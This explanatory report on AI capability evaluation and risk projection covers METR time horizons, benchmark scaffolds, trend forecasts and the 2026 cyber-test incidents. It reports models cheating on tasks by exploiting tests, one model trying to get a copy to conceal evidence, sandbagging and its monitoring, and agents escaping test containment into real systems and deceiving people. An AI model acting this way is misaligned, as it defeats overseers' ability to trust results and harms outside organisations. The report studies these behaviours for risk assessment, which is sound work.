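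### Scaffold and budget

METR tunes the scaffold on one set of tasks and scores the model on another, which helps keep lucky results in tuning from inflating the score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 scaffolds on the same 25 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 50% with all of them. The best scaffold will probably score close to 70% by chance, but it would score about 50% on new tasks.

Choosing the best result on each task after the fact can also inflate a time horizon. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, METR combined the best result by any agent on each task into a single hypothetical agent. That agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used the figure only to check that its tasks could measure longer horizons, and warned that part of the difference was luck.

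The choice of scaffold can greatly change a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and the score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

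ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra both ways (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Its Standard harness (another word for scaffold) is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and summarising long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
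|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, the model did better, and cost less, than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

Models should be compared on their Standard results, which are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared 7.8% with 99.9%, crediting the model with a gain that came partly from the scaffold. A risk model of misuse should use the 99.9% figure, because an attacker can use whatever features the developer sells.

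More elaborate scaffolds don't always help. METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, in February. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled datasets, about what chance would give. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon in only 14.5%. Both products mostly serve users who check in on the work, but METR's tests have no user. GPT-5 under Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted it. Evaluators have to try several scaffolds because nobody can tell in advance which one will suit a model.

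METR checks whether a model had enough tokens by plotting the score it would have had at each level of token use, counting unfinished runs as failures. A curve that flattens well before the limit suggests that more tokens would not help. A jump just before the limit may only mean that the agent submitted what it had after a reminder that its tokens were running out. With Claude Code, Opus 4.5's curve had not clearly flattened at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed. On AISI's cyber range, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do for an attacker who can pay for more tokens.

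### Repeated runs, transcripts and refusals

Repeated runs help distinguish a task the model can't do from one it does only sometimes, but this can take more runs than is practical. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it a combined five attempts at each of two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours. Every attempt failed, but a model with a 45% chance of success would fail five times in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a 10% chance of success at the same 5% level takes 29 failures in a row.

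People also need to read transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. METR read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures and found seven broken or ambiguous tasks. Removing them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR warns that this procedure is biased, because reviewing only failures can only raise the model's score. GPT-5's horizon also rose by 28%, so the comparison between the two models did not change.

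METR also searched for cheating. An AI monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14. Counting those 14 runs, less than 4% of the total, as failures cut the horizon from about 3.8 hours to 2.7. The most generous scoring, which accepts the cheating and drops the seven tasks, gives 5 hours 15 minutes. METR's conclusion was the same under every scoring, because it considered even a 20-hour horizon too short for the risks it was assessing.

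If the question is about misuse, the evaluator should test the model without refusals and filters. Leaving them on can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a strong model could do 80% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses 90% of the requests, and a weaker one could do 50% but refuses 60%. If refusals are equally likely on every task and count as failures, the strong model scores 8% and the weaker one 20%. If the question is what ordinary customers can do with a product, the evaluator should leave the safeguards on.

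### Scoring runs in which the model cheated

In METR's June evaluation (METR, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that the usual corrections no longer gave a usable time horizon. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies the task forbids, to improve the result. In one case, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

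| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Risk question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours (5–40) | How much usable work can the model do? |
| Left out | about 71 hours (13–11,400) | What could it do if nobody had left loopholes? |
| As successes | over 270 hours | Can it get around restrictions? |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds without cheating in three runs, fails without cheating in four and cheats in the other three. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 43% if they are excluded and 60% if they count as successes.

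Counting cheating as failure is the best choice for the research pathway, because a faked result does not advance research. It also suits any attack step that has to produce something that works. The resulting time horizon may be too low, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

Leaving out the runs in which a model cheated works only if the remaining runs are representative. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, the estimated time horizon will be too high. Excluding these runs also left METR with no data for GPT-5.6 Sol on several informative long tasks. The interval for its horizon extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the result is almost useless as an input to a risk model.

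Counting cheating as success makes some sense for loss of control, where the relevant ability is getting around restrictions. But hours are then the wrong unit, because the human baseline is the time an honest solution takes, and a task that takes a person 20 hours to solve might take half an hour to cheat on. The modeller would do better to record how often the model found and used a loophole, and use that rate for a separate factor.

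METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, rather than any of the three horizons, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would give better evidence. Every model would need the same instructions, because METR believes that their exact wording affects how often models cheat.

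### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. A model might sandbag if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it.

There is good evidence that recent models can recognize when they are being tested, but much less evidence that they sandbag. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily identify METR's tasks as tests, and it saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that sandbagging was unlikely. METR also found no sign of sandbagging in 81 transcripts from two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

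METR's monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. At that rate, it would miss sandbagging in a single run 21% of the time, but if a model sandbagged in five runs and the misses were independent, it would miss all five only about 0.04% of the time. The monitor should therefore detect repeated sandbagging, provided that real sandbagging is as visible in a model's reasoning as the artificial kind. OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, but METR did not verify this.

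A model's awareness that it is being tested mainly weakens evidence about propensity, since the model may behave better when it recognises a test. Awareness alone does not lower a capability score. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, weakens any argument that a model lacks an ability, including a safety case based on inability. Suppose a modeller thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and that the test would reveal the ability, if present, 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls from 50% to about 5%. If there is also a 20% chance that a model with the ability would hide it, the chance after a failure is about 19%. Even a test that always revealed an ability the model wasn't hiding would lower this only to about 17%, because a model that hides an ability can fail any number of tasks.

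Evidence from outside a test can help show whether the test understated a model's ability. METR checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results were consistent with its other benchmark scores, and OpenAI told METR that the results were consistent with the growth in effective compute. An underperforming model would escape this check only if it underperformed consistently across many tests, including ones similar to its training tasks.

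METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. But the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR may become more worried if future models appear to misbehave much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. That concern seems right, and it means that clean transcripts will become weaker evidence of good behaviour as models improve.

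### Unreleased models

Even a perfect test of the best public model may understate what AI can already do, because developers use new models internally before releasing them. Outsiders can test those models only if the developer agrees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to such tests for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models of that time.

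METR's November investigation of Anthropic gives some idea of the gap. It included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had earlier estimated that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, when it included newer, unreleased models.

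The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the results from internal models rule out the claim that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise kept its old pace. One could still make that claim from the public models alone. METR is more cautious, partly because growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic redacted from METR's own report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

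A modeller without inside access can at least allow for a delay between a developer having a model and releasing it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release. If horizons double every 131 days, a 60-day delay means the best internal horizon is about 1.4 times the best public one, and a 120-day delay makes it about 1.9 times. This adjustment matters most for the research pathway and for loss of control inside a developer. For misuse by the public, the released models are the right ones to measure, unless someone steals an unreleased model.

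### What an evaluation report must state

McGregor and colleagues start from the assumption that every possible fault in a benchmark will occur, and lower its likelihood only if the benchmark's makers document a countermeasure. A modeller can treat evaluation reports the same way. Before a score enters a risk model, the report should state:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested, when its training ended, whether the public can use it, and which safeguards were on
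- the scaffold and its settings, and which tasks the evaluators used to tune them
- the budget for each attempt, and whether scores were still rising at the limit
- the number of runs per task, and the interval around the score
- whether the tasks or their solutions are public
- how many runs involved cheating, refusals or broken tasks, and the score under each way of counting them
- how the evaluators looked for deliberate underperformance, and how often their method catches known examples
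- which claims rest only on the developer's word, and what the developer could remove or block before publication

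## Projecting a measured trend to a later date

A risk model usually covers a future period, so measurements of existing AI models have to be projected forward. Suppose a health ministry needs 18 months to secure its hospitals' networks. It has to plan for what attackers' AI will be able to do when the work is finished. If time horizons double every 131 days, they will be about 18 times as long by then.

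### Fitting the trend

If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises along a straight line. For a time horizon:

log₂(horizon) = constant + release date in days / doubling time

The analyst plots the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and fits a line by least squares. The fit usually includes only models that were among the best when they came out.

With two models, the doubling time is the number of days between their releases divided by the number of doublings between their horizons. On METR's TH1.1 suite, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is 2.4 doublings in 273 days, or one every 113 days. Starting from GPT-5 instead gives 188 days, and starting from GPT-4 gives 151 days.

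A trend fitted to many models depends less on any one of them, but the analyst still has to choose a start date. METR's January 2026 results give a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An early start date includes years in which developers trained models differently, but a later one leaves few models to fit. *METR Time Horizons* notes that when METR first suggested that growth had sped up in 2024, it had only six data points.

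The shape of the curve is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that for any single measure, several upward-bending curves fit about equally well, so it could not give a precise growth rate. It seems better to run the risk model with trends fitted over two or three time windows than to defend a single window.

### From February to the end of 2026

To project a horizon forward, the modeller multiplies it by the growth expected in the time that passes:

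later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its time horizon is 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, it doubles 2.5 times in the 329 days from release to 31 December, growing 5.7-fold to about 68 hours. The table gives the same calculation for the other windows and for both ends of the interval.

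| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 5.3 hours | From 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 156 hours | 69 hours | 856 hours |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 68 hours | 30 hours | 376 hours |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 38 hours | 17 hours | 211 hours |

The choice of window changes the result fourfold, and the uncertainty in the starting value changes it more than twelvefold. The growth rate matters more over longer periods and becomes the larger source of uncertainty after about 20 months.

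The corners of the table exaggerate the range somewhat, because they require both inputs to be extreme at once. A modeller can instead repeatedly draw the starting value and the doubling time at random from their intervals. If the two errors are independent and the doubling time has METR's interval of 107 to 161 days around the 131-day estimate, most results would fall between roughly 28 and 390 hours.

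Starting from the newest record also tends to make the projection too high, because part of a record score may be luck. Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend. Projecting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, also at 131 days per doubling, gives 45 hours at the end of 2026 instead of 68. The fitted line's value on the starting date is usually a better starting point than the latest model's score.

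METR has since reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which would give a time horizon of 96 hours at the end of the year. METR's TH1.1 horizons for individual models hardly help to choose between the projections. For early April, two months after Opus 4.6, the three doubling times imply 19, 17 and 15 hours, and METR's value for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16" hours. For the end of June they imply 37, 26 and 20 hours, all within the range of 11.3 to more than 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol.

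### METR's investigation at Anthropic

All of these projections assume that growth continues at a steady rate. The most direct evidence that the rate is rising comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

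METR's team examined training compute, staffing, surveys and benchmark results, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that pace, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

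When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations, which are that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A modeller projecting the whole frontier should give the 1.4 considerable weight. The 1.9 is better suited to a model of what happens inside Anthropic.

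METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI now accounts for about 80% of it, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI multiplies its speed by about 1.6. Researchers still use the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

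Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress.

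The two figures need not conflict. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, staff who do everything else 12 times as fast finish the project only 1.8 times as fast. Self-reports may also be too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and offers a low-confidence guess that AI was then worth about as much as having staff work 1.55 times as fast.

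Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's full report, which is about 100 pages long. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". His reason is plausible, but the 80% is still a judgement by people who saw the data, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A risk model should treat the 80% as an expert estimate with a wide interval.

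### Anthropic's twofold threshold

The result matters for Anthropic's policy, which sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at two years' progress in one. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in that conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

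Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. A reader of the public version could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.2.

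METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra went further, reading the November findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

In its May review of the company's February Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

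The estimate is 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic could be above or below the threshold of 2. The threshold may also cover only the acceleration that AI causes, in which case the figure to compare with 2 is nearer 1.6. An early-warning threshold needs a rule for such cases, and the cautious rule is to act once the interval includes the threshold. Under that rule Anthropic should already be acting, whereas requiring the bottom of the interval to pass 2 could delay action for a long time. McCandlish said in November that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

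### Faster or slower from here

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would stop progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz is more worried, and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away.

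The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also expects acceleration. Naam, who disagrees, wrote in November that recent updates from the group's leaders still project a singularity, or runaway AI progress, fairly soon.

Rising revenue could sustain the pace for a while, since it pays for more compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth in leading AI companies' combined revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. But part of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at 3–4x a year and Anthropic's at 10x, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows faster.

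*METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, argues that time horizons will grow more slowly because developers had been expanding reinforcement learning much faster than total compute, which they can't do for long. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 5% of a developer's compute and grows tenfold a year, while total compute grows fourfold. Its share reaches 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. After that, reinforcement learning can grow hardly any faster than total compute. The post expected doubling times to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. It also argues that total compute will have to grow more slowly after 2030, when keeping pace would cost trillions of dollars.

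Toby Ord's explanation of recent progress leads to a similar forecast. He attributes most of that progress to models using more compute when they run. If he is right, growth should soon slow to its pre-2024 pace.

Others doubt that the acceleration extends beyond tasks that software can check. METR acknowledges that its index for Anthropic covers such tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of the four measures it examined, an index built from the benchmark WeirdML V2. Naam's evidence from real work also supports this doubt, because the 80% horizon there has grown slowly.

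These disagreements matter little for a projection of a few months but a great deal for one of a few years. Suppose Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon takes 131 days to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon at the end of 2026 would be 80 hours, compared with 68 if every doubling took 131 days. No current test could distinguish the two. By the end of 2028, the steady rate gives 3,300 hours and the accelerating one gives about 650,000, which is more than 300 years of full-time work. A modeller can defend a projection for the next few months from the trend alone, but a projection to 2028 depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

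### How earlier projections turned out

In March 2025, METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, they would have risen from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about three hours by the release of Opus 4.6. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty interval starting at 5.3 hours. METR had also said that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months, which implied a horizon of 5 to 14 hours. This speculative estimate predicted the result better than the seven-month trend.

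The same study projected that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a doubling time of 131 days gives June 2027 and one of 196 days gives February 2028, both earlier than METR's original range. The date moves to October 2028, at the early edge of that range, only if one combines the slowest doubling time with the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval.

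Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Starting from Opus 4.5, this implied a doubling time of about 185 days, close to the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 reached half that level within weeks of her forecast, and she soon wrote that she had underestimated AI again. TH1.1 can't show how far off she was, because its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

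According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's 3.6-month doubling time does not show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted, although the forecast period has another year left.

These forecasts all erred in the same direction, but they are not independent, since most of the forecasters were looking at the same few charts. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of forecast. Experts greatly overestimated how many novices in Active Site's trial would complete the core laboratory tasks with AI, and Naam's figures suggest that forecasts of real research work have also been too high. *AI 2027* looks too slow to Mowshowitz, who compares it with the speed-up METR found, and too fast to Naam, who compares it with the length of tasks that agents finish inside companies. A modeller should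 not raise every projection just because people underestimated test scores.

### How often to test again

Growth also determines how soon a measurement goes out of date. Between two tests, the horizon grows by:

growth between tests = 2^(time between tests / doubling time)

If time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold (one and a half doublings) in the six months between tests. Suppose a developer tests every six months and wants stronger safeguards in place before any of its models reaches a horizon of 100 hours. It has to put them in place once a model tests at about 35 hours, because a successor could reach 100 hours by the next test.

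| Time between tests | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 6 months | 4.2x | 2.8x | 1.9x |
| 12 months | 17x | 8x | 3.6x |

This margin is a minimum because it assumes smooth growth, while progress comes in steps, one model at a time, and a single release can double the record. Delays also add to the interval. If evaluators need a month to finish a test and the developer needs another to install the safeguards, the interval grows from six months to eight, and the margin rises from 2.8x to 4x. METR says it may measure a public model some time after release, or skip it, because its capacity is limited, so a developer can't rely on METR's public chart as its schedule.

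The margin must also cover measurement error. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is 5.5 times its central estimate. With an error that large and 2.8-fold growth, the developer would have to act at a measured horizon of about 6 hours to keep the true horizon below 100 hours. Testing every three months instead of six would raise that threshold to about 11 hours, while narrowing the error to a factor of two would raise it to about 18 hours, even with six-monthly tests. With measurements this uncertain, building more long tasks to reduce the error would help more than testing twice as often.

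## What capability measurements cannot establish alone

The health ministry that needs 18 months to secure its hospitals could have a perfect forecast of attackers' AI and still not know how many attacks to expect. For many pathways to harm, a capability is necessary but not sufficient. If a certain attack requires a model that can break into hospital networks, then:

chance of harm = chance that such a model exists × chance that harm follows if it does

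The second factor can't exceed 1, so the first is an upper limit on the chance of harm. If there is a 5% chance that such a model exists, the chance of harm is at most 5%. If the model certainly exists, the limit is 100%, which rules out nothing. Good evidence that a capability is missing can therefore settle a question about risk, but most of the question remains open if the capability is present.

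### Equal scores, unequal risk

Suppose two models each take over 30% of the networks in a test without defenders. A company sells model A to approved customers behind filters, and anyone can download model B. The other numbers are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups with access | 20 | 200 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 10% | 100% |
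| Attacks that defenders fail to stop | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate in the test | 30% | 30% |
| Successful attacks per year | 3 | 300 |

Model A causes three successful attacks a year, while model B, with the same score, causes 300. Doubling model A's score would add only three attacks a year. If firms learned to stop 90% of attacks instead of half, model B's total would fall from 300 to 60 without any change to the model.

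Models with similar benchmark scores can behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar.

### Evidence for the other factors

A capability test doesn't show who wants to attack. That information has to come from incident data and threat intelligence, which is what security firms, AI developers and governments learn by watching attackers. IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* reports that one in four malicious breaches in the company's 2026 study were AI-enabled, a 56% increase on the year before. These breaches cost an average of $6 million, about $1 million more than the global average. The figures show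 that attackers are using AI, but not how many breaches would have happened without it. The higher average cost may also reflect a tendency for attackers who use AI to choose richer victims.

Incident data omit incidents that nobody notices. In July, Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the activity, so a count based on victims' reports would have missed both.

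Risk modellers need separate evidence of who can use an AI model, such as login records and security audits, because people its developer has not approved sometimes gain access. Unauthorised users reached Claude Mythos while Anthropic was restricting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026). A modeller who counted only approved customers would have underestimated the number of actors with access.

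Testers can estimate the value of safeguards by trying to get forbidden help from the product as customers receive it, and recording how often they succeed and how long it takes. The time matters because a filter that takes an expert an hour to bypass and a beginner a month mainly reduces the number of beginners who get that help.

Alignment tests provide evidence about a model's propensity to misbehave. Evaluators give the model opportunities to do so and count how often it does. However, a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. The rate also depends on what the model is allowed to do, so a rate measured in a chat window may not hold for an agent that can spend money or run code.

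One useful measure of society's defences is how fast organisations install fixes for known flaws. Suppose half of the firms that still have a flaw fix it every 30 days, and attackers need 20 days to build a working attack. The average firm is then exposed for about 27 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 42 days. But if AI also helps firms patch three times as fast, the exposure falls to about 13 days. We therefore can't tell from a test of attacking skill whether an advance in AI could leave firms more or less exposed.

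Murray and colleagues would prefer a formula that converts capability directly to risk, but they rely on experts to combine all this evidence with the test score. For each factor, the experts estimate a value at five levels of capability, discuss their answers and estimate again. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), did this with scores on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, and calls its result a preliminary demonstration. The experts' knowledge of attackers and defenders therefore limits how accurate the risk estimate can be.

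### What a failed test can support

A model's failure on a test supports a claim of low risk only if the test was easier than the real task in the respects that matter. A model that fails a harder test may still manage the real task, just as someone who can't lift a 50 kg sack may be able to lift a 20 kg one. The evaluators must also have tried hard to bring the ability out, because otherwise the model may have the ability and fail only because of how they tested it.

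The Last Ones, one of AISI's two cyber ranges, had weak security and no defenders, so a model that failed it despite thorough elicitation would probably also fail against a real company of similar size with a security team. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the other range, a hardened network called Zero Energy, are no reason to think small firms are safe from it, since it had nearly completed The Last Ones.

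To rule out a harm, a model's test failures also have to cover every route to it. Irregular points out that attackers can usually carry out a threat through several combinations of capabilities, and a model poses the risk if it has any one of these combinations. Suppose there are three routes, and for each one the tests make an evaluator 95% confident that the model can't take it. If the possible errors are independent, the evaluator can be only 86% confident that the model can't take any of them.

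### Safety cases based on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to keep each one up to date until the system is retired. An inability case is a safety case based on the claim that an AI system could not cause serious harm even without safeguards.

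Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks:

1. The developer divides attacks into known kinds and novel ones.
2. For the known kinds, it lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and starts with those that need the least skill. For example, someone without technical training might use the model to find flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice in cybersecurity could.
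3. It chooses test tasks that stand in for each attack, and sets a pass mark based on what people at the higher skill level can do unaided.
4. It tests the model with thorough elicitation and shows that the results stay below the mark.

If the model can't help with the easiest attacks, the argument goes, it is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones.

Every step in the template's argument rests on an assumption that could be false, and the developer must write down how each could fail. A developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly on. A government's hackers might fine-tune the model on a collection of software flaws that the evaluators don't have. Nobody can test for novel attacks in advance, so the developer has to promise to watch for them and withdraw the model if they appear. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could occur before the developer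 responds, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

The template treats each claim as true or false, though Goemans and colleagues, who created it, suggest that later versions should give probabilities. Probabilities would expose the weakness of long arguments. If a case needs ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Goemans and colleagues also chose not to state the acceptable risk as a number, because they thought a number would imply more rigour than the field had. A related paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), sketches an inability case but does not claim that it would be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems.

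Inability arguments get weaker as models pass more tests. If a model can't help with the easiest attack, a developer can argue that it can't help with harder ones either. Once it can help with the easiest, the developer has to examine the harder ones separately. The remaining tests are fewer and more expensive, and it is less clear whether they are easier than the real task. Eventually a model passes those too. OpenAI could not now make an inability argument for GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at its Critical cyber level.

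A developer in that position has two other arguments, which Goemans and colleagues call control and trustworthiness, but capability scores support neither. The control argument is that safeguards prevent the model from doing harm, and the trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even though it could do harm.

### The 2026 agent incidents

Several incidents in 2026 tested both arguments. AI agents undergoing cyber evaluations reached real systems or people outside the test, and ability, behaviour and containment contributed in different proportions:

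| Tests run by | Ability | Behaviour | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (July) | High, including previously unknown flaws and cooperation among many agents | The agents acted against the aims of their assigned tasks | Isolation failed, and the agents had reduced safeguards |
| Anthropic (April to July) | Mostly basic, well-known techniques | The models took real systems for part of the exercise, and one kept going after recognising that they were real | The test machines had internet access by mistake |
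| AISI (July) | Long, deceptive efforts that failed in the most serious cases | Agents tried to deceive real people without any instruction to do so | AISI had allowed internet access and had no live monitoring designed for the test |

Meta reported a similar incident, in which a mistake in a test's setup gave its model internet access. IBM reported that the security firm running the test called the attack unsophisticated.

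Anthropic's case shows that some incidents require little skill once containment has failed. The three models had the same kind of opportunity, but only the newest stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, so it is only weak evidence that newer models behave better.

Two models with similar results on The Last Ones also behaved differently at AISI. In the tests that led to the incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But some agents built on what others had left online, and most of the actions belonged to one connected effort, so the runs were not independent and the evidence for a difference is weaker.

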